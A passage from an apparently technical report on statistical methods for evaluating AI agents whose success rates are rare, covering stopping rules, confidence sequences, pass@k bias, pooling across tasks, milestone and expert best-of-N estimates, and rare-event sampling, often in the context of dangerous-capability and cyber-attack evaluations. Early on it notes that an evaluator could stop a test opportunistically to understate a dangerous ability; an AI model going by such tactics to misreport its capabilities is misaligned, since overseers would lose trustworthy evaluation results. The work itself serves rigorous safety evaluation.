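Frequentists reply that an evaluator can use a stopping rule to mislead. Kueffner, Meggendorfer and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Sequences for Online Statistical Model Checking of Markov Decision Processes*, explain that someone who recalculates an ordinary interval after every trial will find one that excludes the true rate if they continue for long enough. Pace and Salvan (2020), in *Likelihood, Replicability and Robbins' Confidence Sequences*, simulated tests that grew from 100 to 4,000 trials, with true rates of 50%, 70% and 90%. In about 42% of the tests, the ordinary 95% interval excluded the true rate at some point. In 12%, two intervals from the same test didn't overlap. A developer who wanted to report a low success rate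 for a dangerous ability could stop when the interval happened to be low.

Stopping at the first success can also lower a Bayesian interval's coverage at a particular true rate. At 1%, the coverage of the uniform-prior interval drops from 94.8% in the fixed design to 79.4% in the first-success design. Average coverage over all rates from 0 to 100% remains 95%, but that is little help to someone testing an agent with a 1% rate. A Bayesian would answer that anyone who expects rates near 1% should use a different prior, but evaluators with different expectations would then report different intervals from the same trials.

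Frequentist coverage is the better standard for an interval in a published evaluation, because readers disagree about priors and the people who choose when to stop may have a stake in the result. The choice of standard has little practical effect if the evaluator uses Clopper–Pearson. The same formula keeps the error on each side at 2.5% or less in the fixed, stopped-extension and first-success designs, so a reader who knows the counts but not the stopping rule can still use the interval.

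### How much the prior matters

The mean of the Bayesian posterior is

(k + a) / (n + a + b)

so the prior has the same effect on the mean as a extra successes and b extra failures. With few real successes, the imaginary ones matter a great deal.

| Result | Observed rate | Mean with uniform prior | Mean with Jeffreys's prior |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 of 20 | 0% | 4.5% | 2.4% |
| 0 of 200 | 0% | 0.50% | 0.25% |
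| 1 of 200 | 0.50% | 0.99% | 0.75% |
| 10 of 2,000 | 0.50% | 0.55% | 0.52% |

After one success in 200 trials, the estimate under the uniform prior is almost double the observed rate. After ten in 2,000, the estimates under both priors nearly match it. *Practical Boundary Degeneracy and Reverse-Martingale Limits in Sequential Binary Models* (2026) notes that such estimates never reach exactly 0 or 1. An evaluator can therefore report a nonzero rate after 200 straight failures, but that figure depends mostly on the prior.

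A uniform prior implies a 99% chance that the success rate is above 1%. Few evaluators would believe that about a task chosen because agents almost never solve it. They could instead use a beta prior with a = 1 and b = 99, which has a mean of 1%. After one success in 200 trials, the posterior mean is 0.67%.

Such a prior can be badly misleading if it is wrong. Suppose an evaluator uses it in the first-success design and the true rate is 5%. If the first success comes after trial 10, the whole 95% interval is below 5%, so the interval contains the true rate only 40% of the time. Bowyer and colleagues avoid informative priors because the information behind them is usually unavailable or unreliable.

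Jeffreys's approach also makes the stopping rule matter again. His general rule derives a prior from how informative an experiment is at each possible p. For a fixed number of trials, the rule gives the beta prior with a = b = ½. For a test that runs until the first success, with no cap, it gives a prior proportional to 1/(p√(1 − p)), which puts more weight on low rates. If the first success comes on trial 100, the posterior mean is 1.49% with the first prior and 1.00% with the second. Following Jeffreys's rule strictly therefore violates the likelihood principle.

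### Confidence sequences

A 95% confidence sequence gives an interval after each trial, and in at least 95% of tests, all of those intervals contain the true rate. An ordinary 95% interval has that chance of containing the true rate only at one sample size, planned in advance. With a confidence sequence, an evaluator can check the interval after every trial, stop for any reason and resume later, and the guarantee still holds.

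Herbert Robbins and colleagues developed the idea in the 1960s. Gandy, Hahn and Ding (2017), in *Implementing Monte Carlo Tests with P-value Buckets*, give a simple version for success rates. After k successes in n trials, the interval contains every p for which

(n + 1) × C(n, k) × p^k × (1 − p)^(n − k) > 0.05

The evaluator tests each candidate rate p with a ratio of two probabilities of the observed count. The numerator is the count's average probability over all rates from 0 to 100%, which is 1/(n + 1) for any count. The denominator is its probability if p is the true rate. The evaluator rejects p if the ratio ever reaches 20. If p is the true rate, the ratio starts at 1 and its expected value stays at 1, like a gambler's money in a fair game, so the chance of ever rejecting the true rate is at most 1 in 20, or 5%.

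For example, the average probability of 200 straight failures is 1/201, or about 0.5%. For an agent with a 4.1% success rate, the probability is about 0.025%, one-twentieth of the average, so the upper limit is 4.1%.

Pace and Salvan point out that this method satisfies both sides of the dispute over stopping rules. The interval depends only on the likelihood and a set of weights, so it obeys the likelihood principle. If the weights are treated as a prior, the interval contains every rate whose posterior density is at least a twentieth of its prior density. Its 95% guarantee also holds for every true rate, even if the weights describe reality poorly.

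The confidence sequence is wider than the Clopper–Pearson interval. With equal weights, its upper limit after 200 straight failures is 4.1%, compared with 1.8% for Clopper–Pearson, and it takes 500 straight failures to reach 1.8%. *On the expected runtime of multiple testing algorithms with bounded error* (2018) gives bounds on the width of both intervals. Both bounds shrink roughly in proportion to one over the square root of the number of trials, but the bound for the confidence sequence has an extra factor that grows slowly.

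An evaluator can reduce the penalty by choosing better weights before the test. The table compares equal weights with weights from a beta distribution with a = 1 and b = 99, which has a mean of 1%.

| Result | Clopper–Pearson | Confidence sequence, equal weights | Confidence sequence, weights centred on 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 of 20 | 0–16.8% | 0–26.1% | 0–14.7% |
| 0 of 200 | 0–1.8% | 0–4.1% | 0–2.0% |
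| 1 of 100 | 0.025–5.4% | 0.0005–9.5% | 0.013–6.0% |
| 1 of 200 | 0.013–2.8% | 0.0001–5.2% | 0.006–3.1% |
| 6 of 20 | 11.9–54.3% | 7.5–62.7% | 1.6–81.9% |

With the second set of weights, the confidence sequence gives an interval only slightly wider than Clopper–Pearson when successes are rare, such as one in 200 trials. After 20 failures, its upper limit is even below the Clopper–Pearson limit, because the sequence can use its whole 5% error on one side. If the task turns out to be easy, the interval becomes very wide but remains valid. A Bayesian interval that wrongly assumes successes are rare can have coverage as low as 40%.

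Some other confidence sequences are almost useless for rare successes. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (2026), a paper on checking explanations of how models work internally, uses one based on Hoeffding's inequality, which holds for any outcome between 0 and 1. Its half-width after n trials is

√(ln(2/δₙ) / (2n)), where δₙ = 6 × 0.05 / (π²n²)

At n = 200, the half-width is 19 percentage points, so the upper limit after 200 failures is 19%. The half-width depends only on n, so it doesn't shrink when successes are rare, even though the observed rate then varies little. *Time-uniform, nonparametric, nonasymptotic confidence sequences* (2018), a standard reference, includes versions with beta weights, which are better suited to counts near zero.

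Evaluators can also use a confidence sequence to decide that a rate is too low to matter. *Practical Boundary Degeneracy* proposes stopping when the whole interval is below a chosen threshold, which keeps the chance of wrongly declaring the rate to be below it to 5% or less. With a threshold of 1%, this takes 984 failures in a row with equal weights and 473 with weights centred on 1%. A test with a fixed number of runs needs 299, but the evaluator must choose that number in advance.

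### Use in evaluating models and robots

Confidence sequences are already common in research on evaluation methods. *Efficient Sequential Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) uses one for a model's average score on a benchmark, and chooses each question by predicting from older models' results which ones the new model will answer correctly. *AV-AIVAT* (2026) uses one for agents that play games with hidden information, such as card games, and stops when the interval around an agent's average winnings is narrow enough. *Chance-Constrained Inference for Hallucination Risk Control in Large Language Models* (2026) uses one for the rate of bad answers to a prompt, and stops sampling when the interval is entirely above or below the acceptable rate.

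Robotics researchers also need to limit trials, since each one takes time on real hardware. *Is Your Imitation Learning Policy Better than Mine?* (2025) compares two robot controllers by their successes and failures, using a method that can stop as soon as one is clearly better. The method needed up to 32% fewer trials than other sequential methods. *Beyond Binary Success* (2026) extends such comparisons to partial progress on a task, and *AnyRank* (2026) ranks several controllers. Measuring partial progress could help with agents too, since an agent that almost never finishes a task may still get further on some runs than others.

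Mistakes with adaptive stopping are also common. Kueffner and colleagues reviewed methods for estimating the behaviour of systems with unknown probabilities. These methods collect samples, calculate intervals and collect more samples if the result is too wide. Six earlier papers had used the full error allowance at every repeat, which invalidated their proofs. Kueffner and colleagues' own tool corrects this error and, with confidence sequences and a better sampling procedure, needed on average 50 times fewer samples than the previous best tool.

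The choice of interval can also affect when a stopping rule is met. Shen and colleagues declared a coding agent's run lost once the one-sided 95% Wilson upper limit on the success rate of restarts fell below 15%. If an evaluator checks that limit after every restart, 16 failures in a row are enough. But an agent with a 15% success rate has a 7.4% chance of failing 16 times in a row, which is above the nominal 5%. Waiting for 19 failures, as a one-sided Clopper–Pearson limit requires, lowers that chance to 4.6%.

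In their method for repeating benchmark tasks, Cheng and colleagues avoid the issue by choosing every run before seeing any results. They call an interval "honest" if it reaches its stated coverage for every possible set of outcomes, and warn that choosing repeats based on earlier results needs a separate proof. The 20-to-200 rule chooses its repeats this way, so it needs such a proof.

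## Combining and comparing tasks with different trial counts

A staged test gives hard tasks more trials than easy ones. Under the 20-to-200 rule, a task the agent never solves gets ten times as many trials as one it solves within the first 20. The extra trials help the evaluator judge each hard task, but they distort a benchmark's overall score if the evaluator pools the trials from all tasks.

### Adding up trials or averaging tasks

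Suppose the agent has a 10% success rate on half of a benchmark's tasks and 0.5% on the other half, so the average is 5.25%. In the first-success design with a cap of 200, an easy task takes 10 trials on average and almost always ends in a success. A hard task takes 127 trials on average and ends in a success 63% of the time. Dividing all successes by all trials, which statisticians call pooling, gives about

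(1 + 0.633) / (10 + 126.6) = 1.2%

The pooled rate is less than a quarter of the true average. Hard tasks take up 93% of the trials, so the pooled rate is close to the rate for hard tasks. It also depends on the evaluator's stopping rule, not only on the agent.

Averaging the individual tasks' observed rates has the opposite problem. Stopping at the first success inflates each task's rate, to an average of 25.6% for the easy tasks and 2.6% for the hard ones, so the average over all tasks is 14.1%, more than two and a half times the true figure.

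| Design | Average trials, 10% task | Average trials, 0.5% task | Pooled rate, large benchmark | Average of observed task rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed design | 200 | 200 | 5.25% | 5.25% |
| Full extension | 42 | 183 | 2.3% | 6.0% |
| Stopped extension | 21 | 128 | 1.9% | 5.9% |
| First-success design | 10 | 127 | 1.2% | 14.1% |

With either extension, the average of the task rates is only slightly too high, but the pooled rate is still less than half the true average.

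Averaging only the first 20 trials of each task gives an unbiased result even when some tasks were extended, because those trials always take place. This is a poor estimate for a single task, since it is 0% for every extended task, but over many tasks the errors largely cancel out. On 100 tasks with a 1% success rate, the root-mean-square error of the average is 0.22 percentage points with the first 20 trials and 0.76 with the observed rates from the full extension. The later trials are still needed for conclusions about individual tasks. In the first-success design, only the first trial of each task is certain to take place, so the same method has an error of 1 percentage point on these tasks.

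The average doesn't have to give every task the same weight. *CUA-SWE* has 36 web tasks and 20 mobile tasks, and its overall score weights its four domains equally, so each mobile task counts 1.8 times as much as a web task. Such weights are a matter of judgement, but the benchmark's designers can set them before any trial, whereas with pooling the results determine them.

### "Solved at least once" depends on the number of trials

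Many benchmarks count a task as solved if any trial succeeds. On 100 tasks with a 2% success rate per trial, an agent would solve about 33 with 20 trials each and about 98 with 200 trials each.

Different models sometimes get different numbers of trials. According to *PythonSaga* (2024), a benchmark of programming problems, the developers of the StarCoder model used 200 samples per problem for open models and 20 for models available only through a company's interface. Average success rates can still be compared, although those based on 20 samples are less precise. Comparing how many problems each model solved at least once would be meaningless.

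Even a few extra attempts can reverse a ranking. *CWE-bench* (Gonzalez-Pumariega, Jagannath and colleagues, 2026) gave eleven agents four attempts at each of 250 tasks that involved finding and repairing security flaws in real software. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 64.2% of attempts and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash in 57.6%. But DeepSeek solved slightly more tasks at least once, 73.6% compared with 72.8%, because it succeeded in some but not all of its attempts on 92 tasks, while GPT-6 Astra did so on only 44. If only one of the two had been given four attempts and the other just one, the agent with four would have led, by about 15 percentage points if it was GPT-6 Astra and about 9 if it was DeepSeek.

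The same problem affects claims about combining agents. Claude Opus 5.5 solved 198 of the 250 tasks at least once, and the three leading agents together solved 226. Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues suggest systems that combine several agents. However, the three agents had twelve attempts per task between them, and Claude Opus 5.5 might have solved some of the extra 28 tasks alone with eight more attempts. Nguyen raises this objection to his own results, in which six configurations of a coding agent each ran once on 70 tasks. The best configuration solved 44 tasks, and all six together solved 50. Even if all six were equally good, a task with a 50% success rate would have a 98% chance of being solved at least once in six runs.

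Two models are therefore comparable on this measure only if both are allowed the same number of trials, even if they don't complete the same number. If both tests continue until the first success or trial 200, "solved within 200 trials" means the same for both. The same number of trials can still cost very different amounts. An attempt on *CWE-bench* cost $3.87 on average with GPT-6 Astra and $0.04 with DeepSeek, so DeepSeek could make almost a hundred attempts for the price of one with GPT-6 Astra.

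### The pass@k estimator

Evaluators can put tests of different lengths on the same scale by estimating pass@k for one value of k. The usual estimator, described earlier, comes from Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, which introduced OpenAI's Codex model and a set of 164 programming problems called HumanEval. With c successes in n trials, and n at least k, the estimate for one task is

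1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

The benchmark's score is the average of the estimates for all tasks. Chen and colleagues drew 200 samples per problem and estimated pass@k for k up to 100.

For example, suppose an agent succeeds twice in 200 trials and the evaluator wants pass@20. The chance that a random group of 20 trials misses both successes is

C(198, 20) / C(200, 20) = (180 × 179) / (200 × 199) = 0.81

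so the estimate is 19%. With a true success rate of 1%, pass@20 is 18.2%.

Putting the observed success rate into 1 − (1 − p)^k gives a biased estimate of pass@k, and Chen and colleagues show that this estimate can look better simply because there are more samples. For an agent whose true success rate stays at 1%, the estimate of pass@20 averages 12.1% after 20 trials and 17.4% after 200.

Chen and colleagues' proof that their estimator is unbiased assumes n is fixed, so c follows a binomial distribution. Multiplying the fraction above by the number of ways to get c successes, C(n, c), gives C(n − k, c). Each term in the average is then (1 − p)^k times the probability of c successes in n − k trials. Those probabilities add to 1, so the average is (1 − p)^k, the chance that k trials all fail.

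If the evaluator stops because of a success, c no longer follows the binomial distribution for the observed n, and the proof fails. In the full extension, a test that stops after 20 trials has at least one success, so its estimated pass@20 is always 100%. For a task with a true pass@20 of 18%, the average estimate across stopped and extended tests is 32%.

If the evaluator records the trial on which each task was first solved, the share of tasks solved by trial k is an unbiased estimate of the benchmark's average pass@k, for any k up to the cap. This holds in all four designs, because each continues at least until the first success or the cap. For one task the estimate is always 0% or 100%, so it is useful only as an average over many tasks. In the fixed design, Chen and colleagues' estimator is better because it uses every success and varies less.

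### Tasks that one agent never solved

Nguyen's experiments with a small coding agent show that singling out unsolved tasks can easily make a comparison misleading. In eight runs on each of 128 tasks, the original agent never solved 83, always solved 10 and had mixed results on the other 35. Two modified versions solved seven of the 83, succeeding in 10 of 664 runs.

One version edited files differently, and the other added a sub-agent step. The original agent had also failed all 664 of its runs on the 83 tasks. If the agents were equally good, the chance of such a lopsided result would be about 0.2% under a test that didn't account for how the tasks were chosen.

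That calculation is wrong because the original agent's zero is not a fair measurement. The 83 tasks were in the group only because all eight of its runs on each had failed, so the selection favored tasks where it had been unlucky. The new runs were not selected by outcome. According to Nguyen, the original agent would occasionally have solved some of these tasks anyway.

The numbers fit this explanation well. Suppose 12 of the 83 tasks had a 10% success rate and the other 71 were impossible. Running the original agent eight more times on each task would then produce about 9.6 successes, spread over about seven tasks. The modifications may still have had an effect, but the ten successes are no reason to think so.

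A fair comparison includes all 128 tasks, on which the modified agents succeeded in 219 of 1,024 runs and the original in 200 of 1,024. One modified version had 101 successes, compared with 103 for the original agent running alongside it. The other had 118 to the original's 97, but it missed the threshold Nguyen had set before the test. Seventy-six tasks remained unsolved after all 16 runs.

### Selecting tasks after seeing the results

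Selecting tasks because the agent solved them inflates their observed success rates, just as reporting only the batches with a success does. Running more trials per task reduces this inflation. If every task has a true success rate of 1%, the average observed rate among tasks with at least one success falls from 5.5% with 20 trials per task to 1.15% with 200, because most tasks then have at least one success. To study the solved tasks further, an evaluator should run a fresh batch of trials on them.

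An early success is also less informative when a task is singled out because it was solved first. Suppose an evaluator tests 100 tasks, each with a 1% success rate, running one trial on every task per round. There is an 87% chance that the agent solves at least one task by the end of the second round. The 95% Clopper–Pearson interval for the first task solved has a lower limit of 2.5% if the success came on trial 1 and 1.3% if it came on trial 2. Both limits are above the true rate, so the interval for that task excludes the true rate at least 87% of the time.

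The interval works for a task chosen in advance, but here the evaluator chose the task for its result. One remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the permitted error by the number of tasks. With 100 tasks, the lower limit after a success on the first trial drops from 2.5% to 0.025%. The success is still good evidence that the agent can solve at least one task in the set, but much weaker evidence that it solves that particular task often.

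More tasks also mean more opportunities for a false success. A grader that wrongly passes one failed run in 3,900 is accurate enough for 200 trials on one task. But over 100 tasks with 20 failed runs each, it has a 40% chance of wrongly passing at least one.

Selecting the best of several agents has the same effect. Nguyen compared five modified versions of the coding agent with the original on 48 tasks, and the best version scored 6.2 points higher than the original. On new tasks, that version scored 0.35 points lower than the original. He estimates that even if all five had been no better than the original, the best would have led by 2.4 points on average.

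### Estimating how task success rates vary

The methods above treat each task separately and then combine the results. A hierarchical model instead assumes that the tasks' success rates come from a common distribution, which it estimates from all the results. Results on other tasks then help interpret a single success or a string of failures.

Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models*, use a beta distribution with parameters a and b. If a task's success rate comes from that distribution, the probability of k successes in n trials is

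C(n, k) × B(k + a, n − k + b) / B(a, b)

where B is the beta function, a standard function that makes the probabilities add up to 1. This is the beta-binomial distribution. The evaluator multiplies the probabilities for all tasks and finds the a and b that make the product largest. Tasks can have different numbers of trials, because each has its own n.

Suppose the fit gives a = 1 and b = 99, which means an average success rate of 1%. A task with one success in 20 trials has an observed rate of 5%, but its estimated rate is (1 + 1)/(20 + 100), or 1.7%. A task with no successes in 200 trials has an estimated rate of 0.33%. The calculation is the same as with a Bayesian prior chosen in advance, except that here the prior is estimated from the other tasks. The estimate is therefore less reliable for a task that differs from the rest of the benchmark.

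Kazdan and colleagues also change which tasks get more trials. Their method always picks the task with the fewest successes so far, breaking ties by fewest attempts, so a task that has succeeded once gets no more trials until every other task has also succeeded. They argue that this doesn't distort the fit, because the choice of the next task depends only on earlier results. Those choices add a factor to the probability of the whole record, but it doesn't contain a or b, so the best-fitting values of a and b stay the same. This also holds for the first-success design and both extensions.

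They tested their predictions on existing sets of 10,000 attempts per problem, covering mathematics, programming and harmful requests. Their method predicted pass@k from a small share of those attempts more accurately than two earlier methods. One of these, which fits a straight line on logarithmic scales, sometimes predicted that more than 100% of problems would be solved.

Kazdan and colleagues' method is weakest on tasks without a success, because it assumes that every task has a success rate above zero. If one task is impossible, the method eventually uses all the remaining trials on it, so the number of trials per task needs a cap. The predicted share of tasks solved also keeps rising toward 100% as the number of trials grows. For example, a beta distribution with a = 0.2 and b = 3.8, which has an average success rate of 5%, implies that the agent will solve 56% of tasks within 200 trials,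 80% within 10,000 and 92% within a million. If a third of the tasks are impossible, the last two figures are too high, because the agent can solve at most two thirds.

An evaluator could add a separate group of impossible tasks to the statistical model and estimate the size of that group. But 200 straight failures are almost as likely for a task with a success rate of one in 100,000 as for an impossible task, so the estimate depends heavily on the assumed shape of the distribution near zero. Kazdan and colleagues acknowledge that the beta distribution may not match a benchmark's actual success rates, in which case the predictions may stay wrong even with unlimited trials.

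### METR's curve and bootstrap

METR uses a different kind of model, in which a task's success rate depends on how long the task takes a human. As METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) explains, the tasks belong to about 80 families, each made up of similar tasks. The predicted success rate on a task of length t is

1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

where h is the length at which the agent succeeds half the time, and β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. Each task enters the calculation through its observed success rate, with a weight of one over the square root of its family's size. A family of 16 tasks therefore counts four times as much as a single task, not 16 times. The number of attempts isn't part of the weight, so an extended task wouldn't dominate the fit as it does with pooling. But if an evaluator stopped at the first success, the inflated observed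 rates would still distort the curve.

METR calculates its intervals with a hierarchical bootstrap. It samples task families with replacement, then tasks within each sampled family, then attempts at each sampled task. It refits the curve to each resample, and the spread of the results gives the interval. The intervals often extend a factor of two in either direction, and METR considers the choice of tasks the main source of uncertainty.

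Whether to resample the families depends on what the evaluator wants to claim. In Nguyen's experiment, the better modified agent's lead of 21 successes was 2.9 times the standard deviation from rerunning the same tasks, which is strong evidence of a difference on those tasks. When he allowed for the choice of software projects that the tasks came from, the one-sided p-value was 0.04, above his threshold of 0.025.

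Bootstrapping attempts adds no uncertainty for a task the agent never solved, though the interval still depends on how often such tasks are drawn. The curve also gives every unsolved task a success rate above zero, based on the task's length and the results on other tasks. With β = 1, it predicts a 1% success rate for a task 99 times as long as h.

Such a prediction is a long extrapolation for strong models. METR estimated that Claude Opus 4.6 succeeds half the time on tasks of about 12 hours, and none of METR's tasks was longer than 30 hours. With β = 1, the predicted success rate is 29% at 30 hours and falls to 1% only at about 1,200 hours. METR designed the method to estimate the task lengths at which agents succeed 50% and 80% of the time, so it isn't a substitute for repeated trials on a task with a 1% success rate.

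Tasks of the same length can also differ greatly in difficulty. *METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories* criticises METR's main model for leaving this out, and argues that this omission makes the 80% figures about ten times too high. METR has tried a version that lets success rates vary around the curve according to a beta distribution, with a variance of one-tenth of p(1 − p), where p is the predicted rate. If every task had a success rate of exactly 1%, the agent would solve 87% of them within 200 trials. With METR's variation around a predicted rate of 1%, it would solve only 25%, because most of the tasks would have rates far below 1% and a few would have much higher ones.

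## What to do when 200 trials produce no success

After 200 failures in 200 trials, the one-sided 95% upper bound on the success rate is 1.5%. This bound applies only to the agent, prompt, tools and per-trial budget tested. The results don't show that the rate is zero, since an agent with a 0.1% success rate would fail all 200 trials 82% of the time.

### The price of more trials

By the rule of three, lowering the upper bound on the success rate to 0.1% takes about 3,000 trials without a success, 15 times the 200 already run. AISI paid about $10 per run on average for its cyber tasks, with a limit of 50 million tokens. At that price, 3,000 runs of a single task would cost about $30,000. The same number of runs on Irregular's network challenge, at $40.18 each, would cost about $120,000.

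By the earlier standard of about 4.3 trials for each attempt an attacker can make, 3,000 trials are worth running only if the attacker could make about 700. For many tasks, the evaluator will look for a way to learn about such low rates with fewer trials.

### The milestone method

Phuong, Aitchison and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Frontier Models for Dangerous Capabilities*, proposed two indirect methods. The milestone method has four steps:

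1. Split the task into milestones that the agent must pass in a fixed order.
2. For each milestone, prepare a starting state in which all the earlier ones are complete, using either a human-written solution or a saved run that got that far.
3. Run several trials from each starting state and record how often the agent passes the next milestone.
4. Multiply these rates to estimate the success rate for the whole task.

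Suppose a task has two stages and the agent passes each one 10% of the time, so its overall success rate is 1%. In 200 complete trials, only about 20 get past the first stage, so the evaluator learns little about the second. The observed success rate has a standard deviation of 0.70 percentage points and is zero 13% of the time. If the evaluator instead runs 100 trials of each stage, each covering only half the task, the product of the two observed rates has a standard deviation of 0.43 points and about a 1 in 19,000 chance of being zero.

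More generally, with N trials of each stage, the squared relative error of the product is approximately the sum of

(1 − pᵢ) / (N × pᵢ)

over all stages, where pᵢ is the success rate at stage i. For the two-stage example this is 18/N, compared with 99/N for N complete trials. Højmark, Pimpale and colleagues (2024), in *Analyzing Probabilistic Methods for Evaluating Agent Capabilities*, prove that N trials of every stage never give a higher variance than N complete trials. Their proof uses this approximation, but the exact variance leads to the same conclusion.

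Milestones can also tighten the upper bound. If the agent passes the first stage 10% of the time but fails all 200 trials of the second, its overall success rate is below about 10% × 1.5%, or 0.15%. The real bound is slightly higher because the 10% is an estimate. Reaching the same bound by testing the whole task directly would take about 2,000 straight failures.

When an agent fails every run at several milestones, the upper limit on its success rate becomes very low. Phuong and colleagues tested two of Google's Gemini 1.0 models on a task with four milestones, and each model failed all ten runs at every milestone. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) reports that this put the 97.5% Bayesian upper limit on the success rate below 1 in 2,700. Forty failures on the complete task would give a limit of 8.6% with the same kind of prior. The milestone-based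 limit comes from multiplying the four rates, so it is only as reliable as the assumption that every success must pass all four milestones.

### Expert best-of-N

If the agent can't pass a milestone, Phuong and colleagues bring in a human expert. At each step, the model generates several possible next actions, and the evaluator ranks them by the probability the model assigned each one. The expert picks the first one that would make progress, and the agent continues from there.

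The evaluator then lowers the estimated success rate to account for the help. Picking the action at position i multiplies the estimate by

1 / (i(i + 1))

which is 1/2 for the top action, 1/6 for the second and 1/12 for the third. These fractions add up to 1 over all positions, so they can serve as a probability distribution over the expert's choices. In information theory, identifying an item with probability q takes log₂(1/q) bits, so the charge is meant to reflect how much information the expert supplied.

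### How the estimates compared with direct trials

Højmark and colleagues tested both methods on ten tasks, several of them adapted from GAIA, a benchmark for general-purpose assistants. The agents debugged code, solved puzzles and analysed data. The researchers chose tasks in which each step depends on the one before, which favours the milestone method.

They ran each complete task 100 times, using OpenAI's GPT-4o or the weaker GPT-3.5 Turbo. They also ran 100 trials of each milestone, starting trials of later milestones from randomly chosen runs that had passed the previous one. For expert best-of-N, they made three runs per task, with 16 proposed actions at each step.

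They graded the complete runs in two ways. Strict grading required the correct value at every milestone, in order, and a correct final answer. The other method checked only the final answer.

| Task | Milestones | Correct final answer | Strict grading | Milestone estimate | Expert best-of-N estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Script editing | 2 | 3% | 1% | 0.1% | 0.8% |
| Debugging | 2 | 40% | 30% | 36.4% | 5.0% |
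| Marathon pace | 2 | 25% | 20% | 17.6% | under 0.1% |
| Collatz sequence | 3 | 76% | 72% | 66.6% | 13.8% |
| Secret Santa puzzle | 3 | 48% | 38% | 31.7% | 1.7% |
| Scavenger hunt | 5 | 79% | 46% | 39.2% | 0.4% |
| Food sales data | 2 | 95% | 73% | 76.9% | 5.5% |
| Fibonacci square | 3 | 29% | 27% | 24.8% | 1.7% |
| Freon volume | 2 | 91% | 58% | 55.6% | 0.2% |
| Repeated doubling | 8 | 96% | 96% | 95.2% | 0.4% |

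The milestone estimates agreed well with strict grading, which enforces the method's assumptions. On nine of the ten tasks, the strict success rate was inside the estimate's 97.5% interval. But evaluators usually care only about the final result, and the milestone estimates were lower than the rate of correct final answers on every task. On seven of the ten, that rate was above the interval.

The milestone method underestimates the success rate because it counts only one route to the goal. In the scavenger hunt, 33 of the 100 complete runs reached the right answer without correctly submitting every milestone in order. The problem is probably worse for realistic tasks. An agent debugging a large program can fix the errors in many orders, so any fixed sequence of milestones leaves out many successful runs.

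The starting states can also bias the estimate. In the script-editing task, only seven of 100 trials passed the first milestone, and their poor solutions made the second milestone harder. When the researchers started the second milestone from a human-written solution instead, the estimate rose from 0.1% to 4.3%, above both directly measured rates. The script-editing task was the only one with a success rate near 1%; the other nine had rates of at least 20% under either kind of grading. The experiment shows that the milestone method can be badly wrong, but not how large the error usually is when successes are rare.

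Expert best-of-N did much worse, and its estimates had little relation to the actual success rates. The method at least halves its estimate at each step, even if every action the model might take would make progress. In the repeated-doubling task, the agent succeeded 96% of the time, but eight top choices in a row give an estimate of (1/2)^8, or 0.4%. Adding a trivial last step, such as printing "hello world", would halve the estimate again without making the task harder. Højmark and colleagues conclude that no general formula can convert the amount of expert help into a success rate.

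They also left failed expert runs out of the average, which should have raised the estimates, but the estimates were still far too low. The charge can also be too small in principle. If only one action in 100 would help at some step, and one happens to appear at the top of the list, the charge is still only a factor of two. The result is therefore neither a reliable estimate nor a reliable bound.

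### From one attempt to many

Even a correct success rate for one complete attempt may not predict what happens over many, because an attacker who has passed two milestones may be able to retry the third without starting again. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues calculate the effect for a task with k milestones, each with a small success rate p, when the attacker can make B attempts, each at a single milestone. The chance of completing the task is about B × p^k if every failure sends the attacker back to the start, and about (Bp)^k / k! if the attacker keeps their progress.

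They apply this to the Gemini record of ten failures at each of four milestones. At 97.5% confidence, the agent's chance of completing the task stays below 1% for up to 185 attempts if every failure resets it, but for only ten if it keeps its progress. In the second case, the highest milestone success rate to consider is 8.8%, the rate at which 40 failures in a row have a 2.5% probability. An agent with that rate has a 0.8% chance of getting the four successes it needs within ten attempts, and a 1.2% chance within 11.

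This is a new calculation from old results, and it relies on strong assumptions. There must be no route to the goal that bypasses the milestones, and the agent must do no better in real use than from the prepared states. Failures at different milestones must also not share a hidden cause. For example, suppose an agent refuses the task in 90% of sessions and passes every milestone in the rest. Two milestones tested in separate sessions would each have a success rate of 10%. Multiplying these rates gives an estimate of 1%, but the agent completes the whole task 10% of the time.

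Milestones are more dependable for showing where an agent fails. *Beyond End-to-End Success* (2026) tested whether agents could reuse information they had found earlier, and found that Gemini 2.5 Flash seemed bad at this mainly because it rarely found the information in the first place. Milestones can also reveal progress before the first success. On AISI's simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network, the average number of steps completed with 10 million tokens rose from 1.7 for GPT-4o to 9.8 for Claude Opus 4.6. The best run reached step 22, and a later model finished the attack.

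### Sampling methods that allow any route

Højmark and colleagues suggest borrowing methods that scientists use to simulate rare events. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) adapts one of them to text generation.

To apply this to an agent, the evaluator could start 200 runs, each with a weight of 0.5%, and pause them partway through. Suppose 190 look stuck and ten look promising. The evaluator continues with 100 runs from each group, copying the promising ones and dropping some of the others. Each group keeps its total weight, so a promising run now has a weight of 0.05% and a stuck one 0.95%. The estimated success rate is the total weight of the runs that succeed. If 20 promising runs succeed and no others do, the estimate is 1%.

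Unlike the milestone method, this method counts successes reached by unexpected routes. If a run that looked stuck succeeds, it adds its 0.95% to the estimate. Liu and colleagues prove that the estimate is unbiased however the evaluator groups the runs, but poor grouping makes it less precise. They tested the method on a small model that wrote a toxic story about once in 80,000 attempts. The best grouping needed about half as many samples as direct sampling, while random grouping needed more than five times as many.

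The best groupings used the model's internal activity, which an outside evaluator often can't see. Copying an agent partway through a task is also harder than copying a half-written story, because the evaluator has to duplicate the agent's practice server, files and open connections.

Another approach, importance sampling, draws outputs from a modified model that produces the rare behaviour more often. It then weights each output by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the modified one. Højmark and colleagues view expert best-of-N as a version of this with the wrong weights. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) explains that even with correct weights, the estimate becomes unstable if the modified model seldom produces some of the outputs that matter, because those outputs get enormous weights.

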